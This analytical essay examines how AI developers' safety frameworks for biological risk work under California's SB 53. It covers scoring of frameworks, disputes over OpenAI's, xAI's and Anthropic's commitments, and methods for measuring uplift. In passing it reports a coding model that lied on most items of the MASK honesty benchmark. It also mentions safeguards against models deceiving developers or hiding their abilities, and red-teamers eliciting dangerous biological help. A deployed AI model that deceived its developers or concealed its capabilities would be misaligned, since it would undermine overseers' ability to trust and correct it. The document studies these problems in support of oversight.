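The sociologist Lauren Edelman described much the same process in employment law. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination but barely explained what compliance required. She used a survey of 346 organizations to trace when they created equal opportunity offices and written anti-discrimination rules. These structures showed attention to the law while leaving managers most of their discretion. She argued that employers are most likely to respond this way when a law is ambiguous, regulates procedure more than results, and is weakly enforced. In later work, she and her colleagues found that judges came to accept the structures as evidence of fair treatment, which meant employers had in effect helped set the legal standard for their own conduct.

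SB 53 has the first two features. Its enforcement may be weaker than in employment law, where people who had lost a job or a promotion could sue. Only California's attorney general can sue a company for violating its safety framework, so a company's interpretation of its own framework could go untested in court for years. However, Edelman measured how widely offices and rules spread, not how much discrimination occurred, so her study explains why companies build such structures but doesn't show that they fail.

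Cary Coglianese and David Lazer gave a more favorable account of this kind of law in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A regulator can prescribe a technology, set a limit on results, or require each firm to study its own hazards and plan how to control them. They called the third approach management-based regulation and argued that it works best where firms differ too much for one technology to suit them all and where officials can't easily measure results. Biological risk from AI meets both conditions very well.

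Food safety is one of their main examples. A meat plant must identify the points where contamination can occur, set a limit at each (a cooking temperature, say), monitor it and keep records for inspectors. The plant writes the plan, but microbiologists know quite well which temperatures kill which bacteria, so an inspector can recognize a bad limit. AI has no such shared science, so an official who thinks Marlow's biological threshold is too high has no established values to compare it with. Coglianese and Lazer also recognized that firms may plan half-heartedly where their interests differ from the public's, so government still has to check the plans. California requires the plan but doesn't require an official to approve it.

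### What five companies promise about biology

The table below compares the biological provisions of five frameworks. Anthropic's entries come from the July 2026 version of its framework. The other entries come from the texts METR had collected by December 2025, except for the steps Google DeepMind takes, which come from a review by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies.

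| Company | What crosses a biological threshold | What the company then undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Keep or improve its current protections, including filters, controlled exemptions for trusted users, attack testing and security controls |
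| Anthropic, novel weapons | The model can stand in for the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need | Extend those protections to more kinds of use; advise policymakers on the most worrying threats |
| OpenAI, "High" | The model gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release; security controls during development |
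| OpenAI, "Critical" | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process through connected equipment | Safeguards during development as well as before release |
| Google DeepMind | The model gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Develop and assess mitigations; review the safety argument before release; revise it later if necessary |
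| Meta | The model would "uniquely enable" one of the company's threat scenarios (its critical level) | Mitigate the risk, or stop development if it can't |
| xAI | The model exceeds numerical limits for malicious use, a category that includes biological weapons | Thresholds, metrics and procedures that xAI "may utilize" |

Most of these companies worry about roughly the same thing, a model that lets people without much expertise do what now takes experts. They differ more in what they compare the model with. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. Those baselines stay fixed as AI improves. The baseline implied by Meta's word "uniquely" probably shifts, because a model that gives dangerous help does not uniquely enable anything if a rival's model gives the same help. If companies read the standard that way, each could cite the others,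 and the industry could pass a level of danger that none of them would have accepted from a single model in 2021.

The second column also leaves a lot to judgment. Two teams could run the same experiment, find that novices with a model completed 20 percent more laboratory steps, and disagree about whether this was "meaningful" or "significant" help. xAI's preference for numbers avoids that argument, but the word "may" weakens its commitment to use them.

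The promises in the third column differ in how firmly a reader could hold the company to them. Anthropic names the kinds of protection it will maintain. OpenAI specifies a result, that safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, and its own staff decide what is sufficient. Google DeepMind describes a process. An outsider could check Anthropic's promise most easily, at least as to whether the named measures exist, but that wouldn't show whether they work.

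### Scoring the frameworks

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, tried to quantify these differences. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a checklist. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion if it doesn't mention the matter, 25 if it addresses it partly, 50 if it has a structured approach with important gaps, and up to 100 if its treatment is exemplary. "We will" scores higher than "we may consider". Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two more reviewed every score for consistency. The team weighted the criteria by importance within four areas, then gave the areas equal weight.

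| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analyzing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

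The low absolute scores are partly due to the benchmark, which the researchers describe as aspirational. Few young industries would do well compared with nuclear power. But the last row shows that a company could score 54 percent, three times the median, just by copying the best existing practice on each criterion.

Two of the detailed findings are relevant to biology. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. Without such a figure, or at least a described scenario, outsiders can't tell whether a biological threshold is in the right place or whether its safeguards are enough. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for kinds of danger they hadn't already listed.

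Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their scores. They scored what companies had written, not what they do, so a firm can score well on an eloquent document that nobody follows, or badly on a thin one despite having careful scientists. They gave credit for having a threshold even if it was too high to catch anything. Other raters disagree about the order. Google DeepMind and Meta scored nearly the same here, but another project, AI Lab Watch, gave them 20 and 5 percent. The researchers' group had also helped G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent, to write its framework. They scored Anthropic's policy as it stood in May 2025, before the company rewrote it, and did not include its separate document for SB 53.

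The scores are therefore best read as a measure of how far each company has publicly committed itself. A company raises its score by replacing "may" with "will", but under SB 53 the same edit lets the attorney general sue if the company breaks the commitment. A cautious lawyer would advise against the edit unless customers, staff or officials gave the company a reason to want the higher score.

### Anthropic's two documents

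The Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, has accused several developers of not following their own frameworks. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out the group's case, including its complaint about what Anthropic put in its legal document and what it left out.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the bill would formalize. In December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect, it published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail such a plan. The Responsible Scaling Policy continues as a voluntary policy.

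Gallagher objects that the compliance framework is much less detailed, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations attached to them. The law enforces this vague framework but not the document that contains the detailed commitments.

Anthropic replies that the compliance framework covers its tiers, approach to mitigations, model weight protection and incident response. The company describes the voluntary policy as its view of best practice, which may go beyond the law or differ from it. The policy and SB 53 do use "catastrophic" differently. In the policy, the word refers to harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. SB 53's definition starts with much smaller disasters, so a document about the largest ones would leave out many events that the statute covers.

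That explains why Anthropic needed a second document, but not why it didn't copy its firmest biological safeguards into it. The most likely reason is the one Marlow's lawyers would give, that breaking a promise in the legal document can lead to a penalty, while breaking the same promise in a voluntary policy mostly can't. If so, SB 53 has made it less attractive for companies to make ambitious commitments where they can be enforced, although lawmakers presumably hoped for the opposite.

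In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's voluntary policy dropped a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful set the pace and the world may be less safe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", in an interview quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. According to KQ2, a spokesperson told CNN that the new policy was the strongest so far on public accountability and transparency because the company would now publish regular reports on its risks and plans.

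Outside opinion on the change was split. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* called it part of a steady weakening of commitments across the leading companies as profit incentives grow. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, judged it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't follow in practice, but raised the concern that others would use the change as an excuse.

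Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, explained the change by writing that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. Admitting that they had them could force a costly slowdown. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict promise can undermine the test that triggers it. Dropping the promise might make the company's testing more honest, though nobody outside the company can check whether it has.

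After the rewrite, Anthropic still says it will maintain its current protections against known biological weapons, whatever rivals do. But its remaining promise to delay applies only to models it calls "highly capable", which it defines by their ability to automate AI research. A model that crossed both biological thresholds but was not "highly capable" in this sense would trigger no commitment to delay, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

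Moving the pledge into the legal document would probably not have preserved it. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework and justify the change afterwards, and Anthropic published its reasons anyway. The company would have had to amend the document before acting, which is a modest benefit, but Gallagher is right that the law doesn't stop a company from weakening its commitments.

### OpenAI's "ambiguous" wording

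The other two disputes are about hacking and honesty, but the frameworks involved also govern biological risk, and a company that interprets one clause in its own favor can interpret others the same way.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* treats it as OpenAI's first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity, though OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it had reached that level. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's own framework required further safeguards for such a model, against behavior such as deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had apparently released the model without them (Fortune, 2026). If the allegation is correct, OpenAI broke its framework and therefore California law.

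OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. It said the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring these safeguards only if a model can also work autonomously over long periods, and the system card included a statement to clarify this. Gallagher writes that two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, thought the original wording was clear.

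OpenAI may well have intended what it says it intended, since drafters often fail to write down a condition that seemed obvious to them. But by Gallagher's account, OpenAI also says that it has no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. Under its reading, the safeguard applies only after the company detects something it can't reliably detect, so it may never apply. OpenAI could avoid this problem by treating the model as High without waiting for proof, as it did for cybersecurity in the same release.

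The attorney general's office told Fortune that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the magazine changed its headline to say that OpenAI disputed the claim. In July 2026, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) raised the question again, reporting that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

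Courts have long tended to read an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer, because the insurer wrote it and could have been clearer. SB 53 contains no such rule for safety frameworks. If it did, OpenAI's concession that its wording was ambiguous would have counted against the company. As the law stands, OpenAI can write a loose sentence, wait until a product depends on it, and then explain what it meant. It could do the same with "meaningful" help to a novice in the biological section.

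### xAI's honesty threshold

xAI's framework of August 2025 contained a number that left little room for this kind of argument. If a model lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will state things it doesn't believe, xAI would not deploy it. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent, according to Gallagher.

xAI answered that the threshold didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on a user's behalf than in one that chats. xAI's reply has some basis, since a benchmark built around conversation may measure little that matters in a programming tool. But the exemption favored the release, and xAI announced it only afterward. If xAI had written beforehand that coding models were exempt, readers could have asked why.

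The exemption would be worse in biology, because selling a model for programming doesn't remove its knowledge of pathogens. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, also a coding model, as High capability in biology.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 percent, one point inside the limit. Perhaps its engineers made the model more honest, or perhaps they worked on it until it passed. A single published figure can't distinguish the two. Stelling and colleagues add that an earlier draft of the framework had specific capability thresholds that the final version lacked, and that Grok 4, released in between, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

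None of this broke SB 53, which wasn't yet in force. The case suggests that a precise threshold is useful but limited. Within days, the Midas Project could cite a specific number, which no one could have done if the standard had only said "significant" or "meaningful". But it was still unclear which models the number covered, and xAI decided that for itself.

### The case for leaving the standard open

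Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House, has defended this arrangement. As Gallagher summarizes him, SB 53's lack of prescription is arguably a strength because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so people who understand it should lead.

Anthropic's revision history supports him. The company issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026. It had earlier dropped a rule that tests should leave a sixfold safety margin in computing power, because its scientists couldn't estimate the margin with confidence. In May 2026 it rewrote its threshold for novel biological weapons to match the threat it was worried about. If legislators had written the earlier definitions into law, companies would now be spending money to satisfy rules that Anthropic had abandoned.

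But not every revision came from better science. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment because of what competitors might do, and knowing more biology or computer science wouldn't have changed that reasoning. A law can solve the problem of competition because it binds every rival, which a single company can't do. Ball's argument is therefore no reason to leave that problem to technologists.

Stelling and colleagues' scores support Ball's case for biological thresholds, but give much weaker support for extending it to most of the governance around them. In risk analysis, where companies must set thresholds and tolerances, a company that combined the best existing practices would score only 39 percent. Nobody yet knows how to do this well, and a legislature that prescribed a method would probably prescribe a poor one. In governance, the same combination would score 75 percent, but the median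 company scores 20. Governance includes having an executive responsible for risk, internal audit and a clear statement of who can stop a release. Banks and airlines have had these practices for decades, and the practices don't go out of date when a new model appears. Yet the median company scored zero on having a risk executive, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

It also conflates whether a standard should be flexible with whether the company should write it. An outside body with enough expertise could revise a biological threshold every few months. Anthropic itself writes in its July 2026 policy that third parties should ideally decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate, and The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported on the company's proposal for mandatory testing of frontier models.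 Anthropic stands to benefit, because rules that bound every developer would remove the disadvantage it complains of. Still, the proposal addresses much of Ball's concern. Technologists would go on writing the safety argument, and an official would only decide whether it was good enough, a decision that Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer now make.

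## How companies decide whether a model is biologically dangerous

A capability threshold has no effect until someone decides that a model has crossed it. The decision usually has five steps. Staff test the model's knowledge of biology, ask experts to probe it, run trials with novices if they have time, compare the evidence with the wording of the threshold, and send a recommendation to an executive for approval. Tern, a second imaginary developer, is as careful as Marlow, but the two could take the same model through all five steps and reach opposite conclusions.

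### Knowledge tests

Companies start with benchmarks because they are quick to rerun on each new model. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, asks about problems that come up in virology laboratories. Experts average 22 percent on it. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable model, Anthropic reported a score of 56 percent.

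Companies could use benchmarks to help rule out danger as long as models did worse than experts, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the researchers behind the laboratory trial described below. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was beating 94 percent of virologists on questions from their own specialties. Benchmarks alone can therefore no longer rule out danger in a leading model. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous either, since answering questions about laboratory work is different from enabling a beginner to do it.

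Marlow and Tern can already differ in which version of a model they test. Suppose Marlow tests a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't had the usual training to refuse harmful requests, while Tern tests the version it plans to sell. Tern will probably record lower scores even if both models have the same knowledge.

Companies may also interpret the same score differently. Anthropic had set 0.80 as a notable score on two long virology tasks. Mythos 5 got 0.91 on one and 0.77 on the other, where two older Anthropic models had scored above 0.80. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that left out steps worth points under the scoring guide, rather than to a loss of ability. That interpretation was cautious and probably right. Another company could use the same kind of reasoning to dismiss a high score.

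### Expert red-teaming

Red-teamers are specialists who try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how good the help was. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used its own panel and outside specialists from Deloitte. The red-teamers praised the model's command of the scientific literature, and two biologists rated it at least as highly as a knowledgeable specialist. The red-teamers also complained that the model overcomplicated its designs, offered optimistic plans that it retracted when they objected, and often carried out a flawed request even after detecting the flaw.

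When a model is this uneven, the result depends on what a company asks its experts. If Marlow asks whether the model saved time, its experts will probably report a lot of uplift. If Tern asks whether the resulting plan would have worked, one serious error is enough for a low rating.

The most worrying result for Mythos 5 came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three pairs included a specialist in plant disease, but two of the other three produced better plans than any of them, which suggests that the model made up for missing specialist knowledge. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. However, only six pairs took part, and the time saved is only an estimate.

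### Trials with novices

The most direct way to measure uplift, the extra help a model gives, is to give one group a model and another group only the internet, and compare how far they get. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory.

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and received no instruction beyond safety training and a short course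 on using AI. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced each one.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded compared with 55.3 percent. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

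Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned. They estimated that access to AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a moderate drop in a novice's chance of success to well over a doubling.

The effect was small partly because the models often gave wrong answers on the task that required the most exact technical detail. Participants may also have used the models badly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help diagnose a failed experiment, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

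*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for models of the same generation when the work was done entirely on a computer. Novices were given eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so many participants probably used them poorly.

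Only 57 people took part, and the researchers didn't randomize all of them, but the gap between 4.16 and 1.4 is still too large to ignore. If Marlow runs a trial on a computer and Tern runs one in a laboratory, Marlow will probably find large uplift and Tern little, even though both have measured something real. The laboratory trial is closer to what an attacker would have to do, but it also tests manual skills that a person could acquire with more than eight weeks of practice.

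No one seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran a planning exercise in which five teams of three worked on paper. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps.

One reason for the shortage is that laboratory trials take too long to fit release schedules. According to METR, companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it. The trial took four people more than a year to set up and run and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models launched before it ended. METR's post proposes running such trials about twice a year, on several models at once, and using the results to check how informative the faster tests are. Companies would then release some models before anyone had tested them properly. The post calls that risk acceptable only if the developer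 can still tighten safeguards after release, which rules out models whose weights anyone can download.

### "Not shown" and "not ruled out"

Two companies can read the same study correctly and still disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Suppose Marlow and Tern both define dangerous uplift as doubling a novice's chance of success, and both have only the pooled estimate from Hong and colleagues. Marlow counts a model as crossing the threshold only when the evidence shows a doubling. The estimate's interval includes 1, which means no effect, so Marlow reports that its model is below the threshold. Tern counts a model as below the threshold only if the evidence rules out a doubling. The interval runs up to 2.62, so Tern treats its model as having crossed.

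A larger trial could have given a clearer result. Hong and colleagues designed theirs on the assumption that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent would require about 250 people in each group, more than three times the actual group size.

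The trial is still informative. Most experts had forecast a larger effect, and METR reports that several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat after seeing the result. That is reasonable, but the result doesn't justify declaring a newer model safe. Hong and colleagues warn that their figures may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

The better rule depends mainly on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If Tern is wrong, it has spent money on unnecessary safeguards and refused some legitimate scientists, but if Marlow is wrong, it has released a model that helps people build weapons. For weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, Tern's rule seems clearly better, at least where the safeguards are affordable. Marlow's rule also gives it an incentive to run a small, weak trial, which is unlikely to show anything, whereas Tern can clear its model only by paying for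 a good trial.

### Judging the evidence against the threshold

OpenAI followed something like Tern's rule in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out long tasks. It classified the system as "High" in biology, the level at which a system could meaningfully help novices. Writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran praised OpenAI for doing this without definitive evidence that the system had reached that level.

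Anthropic had taken a similar approach to Claude Opus 4 that year. According to a summary of its *System card*, the company could not rule out the relevant uplift and released the model under stronger safeguards. Zhang and colleagues describe Anthropic's own trials with novices as showing notable uplift in planning how to acquire a weapon, though such company trials had involved only about eight to ten people. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

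By 2026, Anthropic was in effect using both rules, one for each of its biological thresholds. A model reaches CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds". It reaches CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits their development.

In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether the model passed CB-1, but treated it as having done so. It cited the strong red-teaming results and the model's general ability, and said it would classify such a model as CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary, which is Tern's rule.

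For CB-2, Anthropic weighed the evidence rather than presuming that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold. As evidence that it had, Anthropic cited the crop exercise, the model's results on a prediction task that used unpublished biological data, and experts who called it the strongest model they had evaluated. As evidence that it had not, Anthropic cited the model's poor strategic judgment and how rarely it produced ideas that reviewers considered new. Anthropic also discounted the high scores somewhat because AI models tend to do worse in real work than in tests. It concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

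One item in this reasoning is doubtful. Anthropic listed among the limitations that it couldn't test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. An untested design may or may not work, so this shouldn't have counted as evidence either way. Under Tern's rule, it would have been a reason to assume the worst.

The wording of the threshold also affected the result. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of policy changes, CB-2 previously covered assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". About a month before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic changed the test to whether a model could substitute for scarce experts, and described the change as a clarification. Yet it also judged that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel weapons and materially increase their chances of success,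 which fits the older description rather well. Nothing suggests that Anthropic changed the wording to get Mythos 5 through, and the new version may describe the threat better. But with the older wording and the same evidence, Tern could easily have found that the model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's finding that the model was below CB-2 made less practical difference than it might have, because the company added safeguards against the CB-2 danger anyway. It released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with new filters on advanced biological research, and reserved the full biological abilities for vetted users.

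Later decisions followed the same pattern. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In September, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Its transparency page shows that it also treated the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1. But it considered the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 to provide limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons.

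### Sign-off and the cost of saying yes

At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment on them, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. Outside testers contribute evidence but don't decide.

The pressure Holden Karnofsky described, to declare that models lack dangerous capabilities, would be strongest at this point. Gallagher presents his account as the most revealing explanation of why companies weaken their commitments. She also cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that even a safety-minded company has to protect its profits, because the investors and computing suppliers it depends on won't tolerate commitments that reduce returns. The decision on Opus 4 supports Karnofsky's view that Anthropic made no unreasonable calls, though he isn't a neutral judge of whether it gave in to the pressure. Anthropic applied the stronger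 safeguards under its older and stricter policy, when it could have claimed the evidence was inconclusive.

That decision was a fairly easy test of his view, though, because the safeguards were ready. Suppose Marlow and Tern receive identical findings six weeks before a launch. Tern has had its biological filters running for months, so it loses little by finding that its model has crossed the threshold. Marlow hasn't built any, and the same finding would delay its most important product of the year. Marlow's executive could honestly find the counterarguments more persuasive than Tern's executive does.

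METR recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, partly because recent filters for dangerous content probably took teams of engineers months to build. The advice is mainly meant to prevent a last-minute rush, but it would also make companies more honest in their assessments, because a company that already has the safeguards loses less by admitting that it needs them.

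### Whether a changed model needs new tests

A sign-off covers the model the company tested, but companies often update their models. On February 12, 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult reasoning. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

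The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any safety evaluations for the Deep Think update. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model since the update, so users had it for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

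The inference is plausible but relies largely on timing. ARC-AGI-2 also contains no biology, so the jump in score doesn't show that Deep Think gives better help with a bioweapon. But Google's promise covers any material increase in performance, and a score that more than doubled is hard to describe as anything else. If Google did run the further evaluations, it may well have kept its promise to test, but outsiders had no results to examine when the update came out.

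Google's first answer would be weak even if Deep Think had been running on the old model. The same weights can perform much better with more computing time, better tools or examples to learn from. On a biological design task, Mythos 5 improved on almost every measure when Anthropic gave it a larger budget and graded reports of earlier attempts. A company that retests only when the weights change will miss these gains. Running the full assessment after every small adjustment would be impractical, so a sensible rule would probably use a quick set of biological tests to decide when to repeat it.

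### Common criteria for reporting and deciding

Readers of system cards often can't tell which of these choices a company has made. STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025 to help with this, asks developers to explain what their chemical and biological tests measure, how they ran them, and how the results informed their decisions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the STREAM researchers found no single model report that met the standard's criteria. Even a report that met all of them would show only that the company had described its tests well. The tests themselves could still be poor, though outside scientists would at least be able to see that.

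Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, want companies to set the decision rule as well, before they collect any data. They tried this on an unreleased model, in a study where 527 non-experts wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used the model from the start, some used only internet search, and some drafted plans with search and then revised them with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

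The team counted uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons and equaled at least a tenth of the grading scale. It had to meet both criteria for people planning from scratch and for people revising a plan. The 139 participants in the biological part showed no material uplift, although experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19 percent of the plans made with its help.

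This is a strict version of Marlow's rule, and it makes danger hard to detect. A model that greatly helped beginners start a plan but didn't help people revise one would pass as safe, even though Gupta and colleagues saw the two effects move in opposite directions in at least one of the four fields. They also chose the cut-offs themselves, with advice from experts. Tern could keep most of the method but reverse the burden of proof by setting the largest uplift it will accept and requiring the trial to rule out anything larger.

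Still, their criteria are much easier to check than "meaningful" or "significant" help, because an outsider can say beforehand which result would count. A model could also fail the test. The radiological plans showed material uplift, so Amazon retrained the model and updated its content filters. Amazon reports that the model no longer exceeded the limits when it repeated the test.

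## Plausible deniability and the incentive not to know

Amazon's test gave it extra work that a company could have avoided by skipping the test. When a finding leads to cost, delay or legal trouble, an organization has a reason to avoid making it, or to keep it from the people who would have to act on it. Plausible deniability means arranging who knows what, and what is recorded, so that those responsible can credibly say they did not know.

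In *The logic of strategic ignorance*, the sociologist Linsey McGoey (2012) argued that strategic ignorance, the deliberate use of not knowing, can be an asset, partly because it helps institutions deny liability after a crisis. Her main case was Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure that the US Food and Drug Administration had licensed. In her account, doctors, regulators and manufacturers often compete to show how little they knew about a drug, because anyone who had known of a danger would have to explain why they did nothing.

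In *Ignorance should be no defence when things go wrong* (University of Essex, 2019), an interview about her later book, McGoey distinguishes people who stop uncomfortable truths from coming out from people who refuse to ask the right questions. At Marlow, the first would mean hiding a bad test result and the second never running the test. Not running the test is much harder to prove because there is no result to find. It also looks just like honest ignorance, which is common in a field where good trials take a year.

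### Keeping knowledge away from leaders

Suppose Marlow's executives would rather not learn that their model has crossed its biological threshold. They don't have to lie or destroy anything.

If Marlow runs a narrow test that covers only textbook knowledge, its report can be accurate and still reveal nothing about practical help in a laboratory. Real developers' plans have similar gaps. Stelling and colleagues gave most of them near-zero scores for seeking out unlisted dangers. Those scores show that the plans are narrow but don't establish a motive, and the cost of broader testing may explain most of the narrowness.

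Marlow's scientists could also report their worst findings in a meeting and put only a mild summary in writing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) illustrates the incentive with an engineer who emails his supervisor about a possible hazard in a design. The email is good safety practice but also evidence that the company knew. A spoken warning leaves outsiders little to find, and even an honest witness may remember it vaguely. Biosecurity staff also have a legitimate reason to write less down, because a detailed description of a dangerous capability is itself a hazard.

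A company can split responsibility so that nobody has the full picture. At Marlow, one team knows the test results, another knows how often the filters fail, and a third knows which customers are exempt from them. Each manager can truthfully deny knowing that the model is dangerous in use. AI developers do divide work among teams, as any large company does, but doing it to shield executives is only a possibility. Marlow could also limit what executives learn from contractors by deciding what an outside tester examines, who receives the report and whether there is a written one. Anthropic does not appear to have used Deloitte this way for Mythos 5, since it published some unflattering conclusions from its red-teamers.

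The last method is to control the date of discovery. SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident, but the law doesn't define "discover". A January 2026 guide for company lawyers on Mondaq advises them to define it themselves. A definition helps staff know when the clock starts, but it could also be used to delay a report. Suppose an engineer at Marlow notices an incident on March 1, and the company's definition requires a committee to confirm it. If the committee meets on March 31, the report is due on April 15 instead of March 16. This use of the advice is hypothetical. The guide also recommends making a single executive responsible for accurate reporting, which would make split responsibility a poor excuse.

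### Lawyers and Meta's research on teenagers

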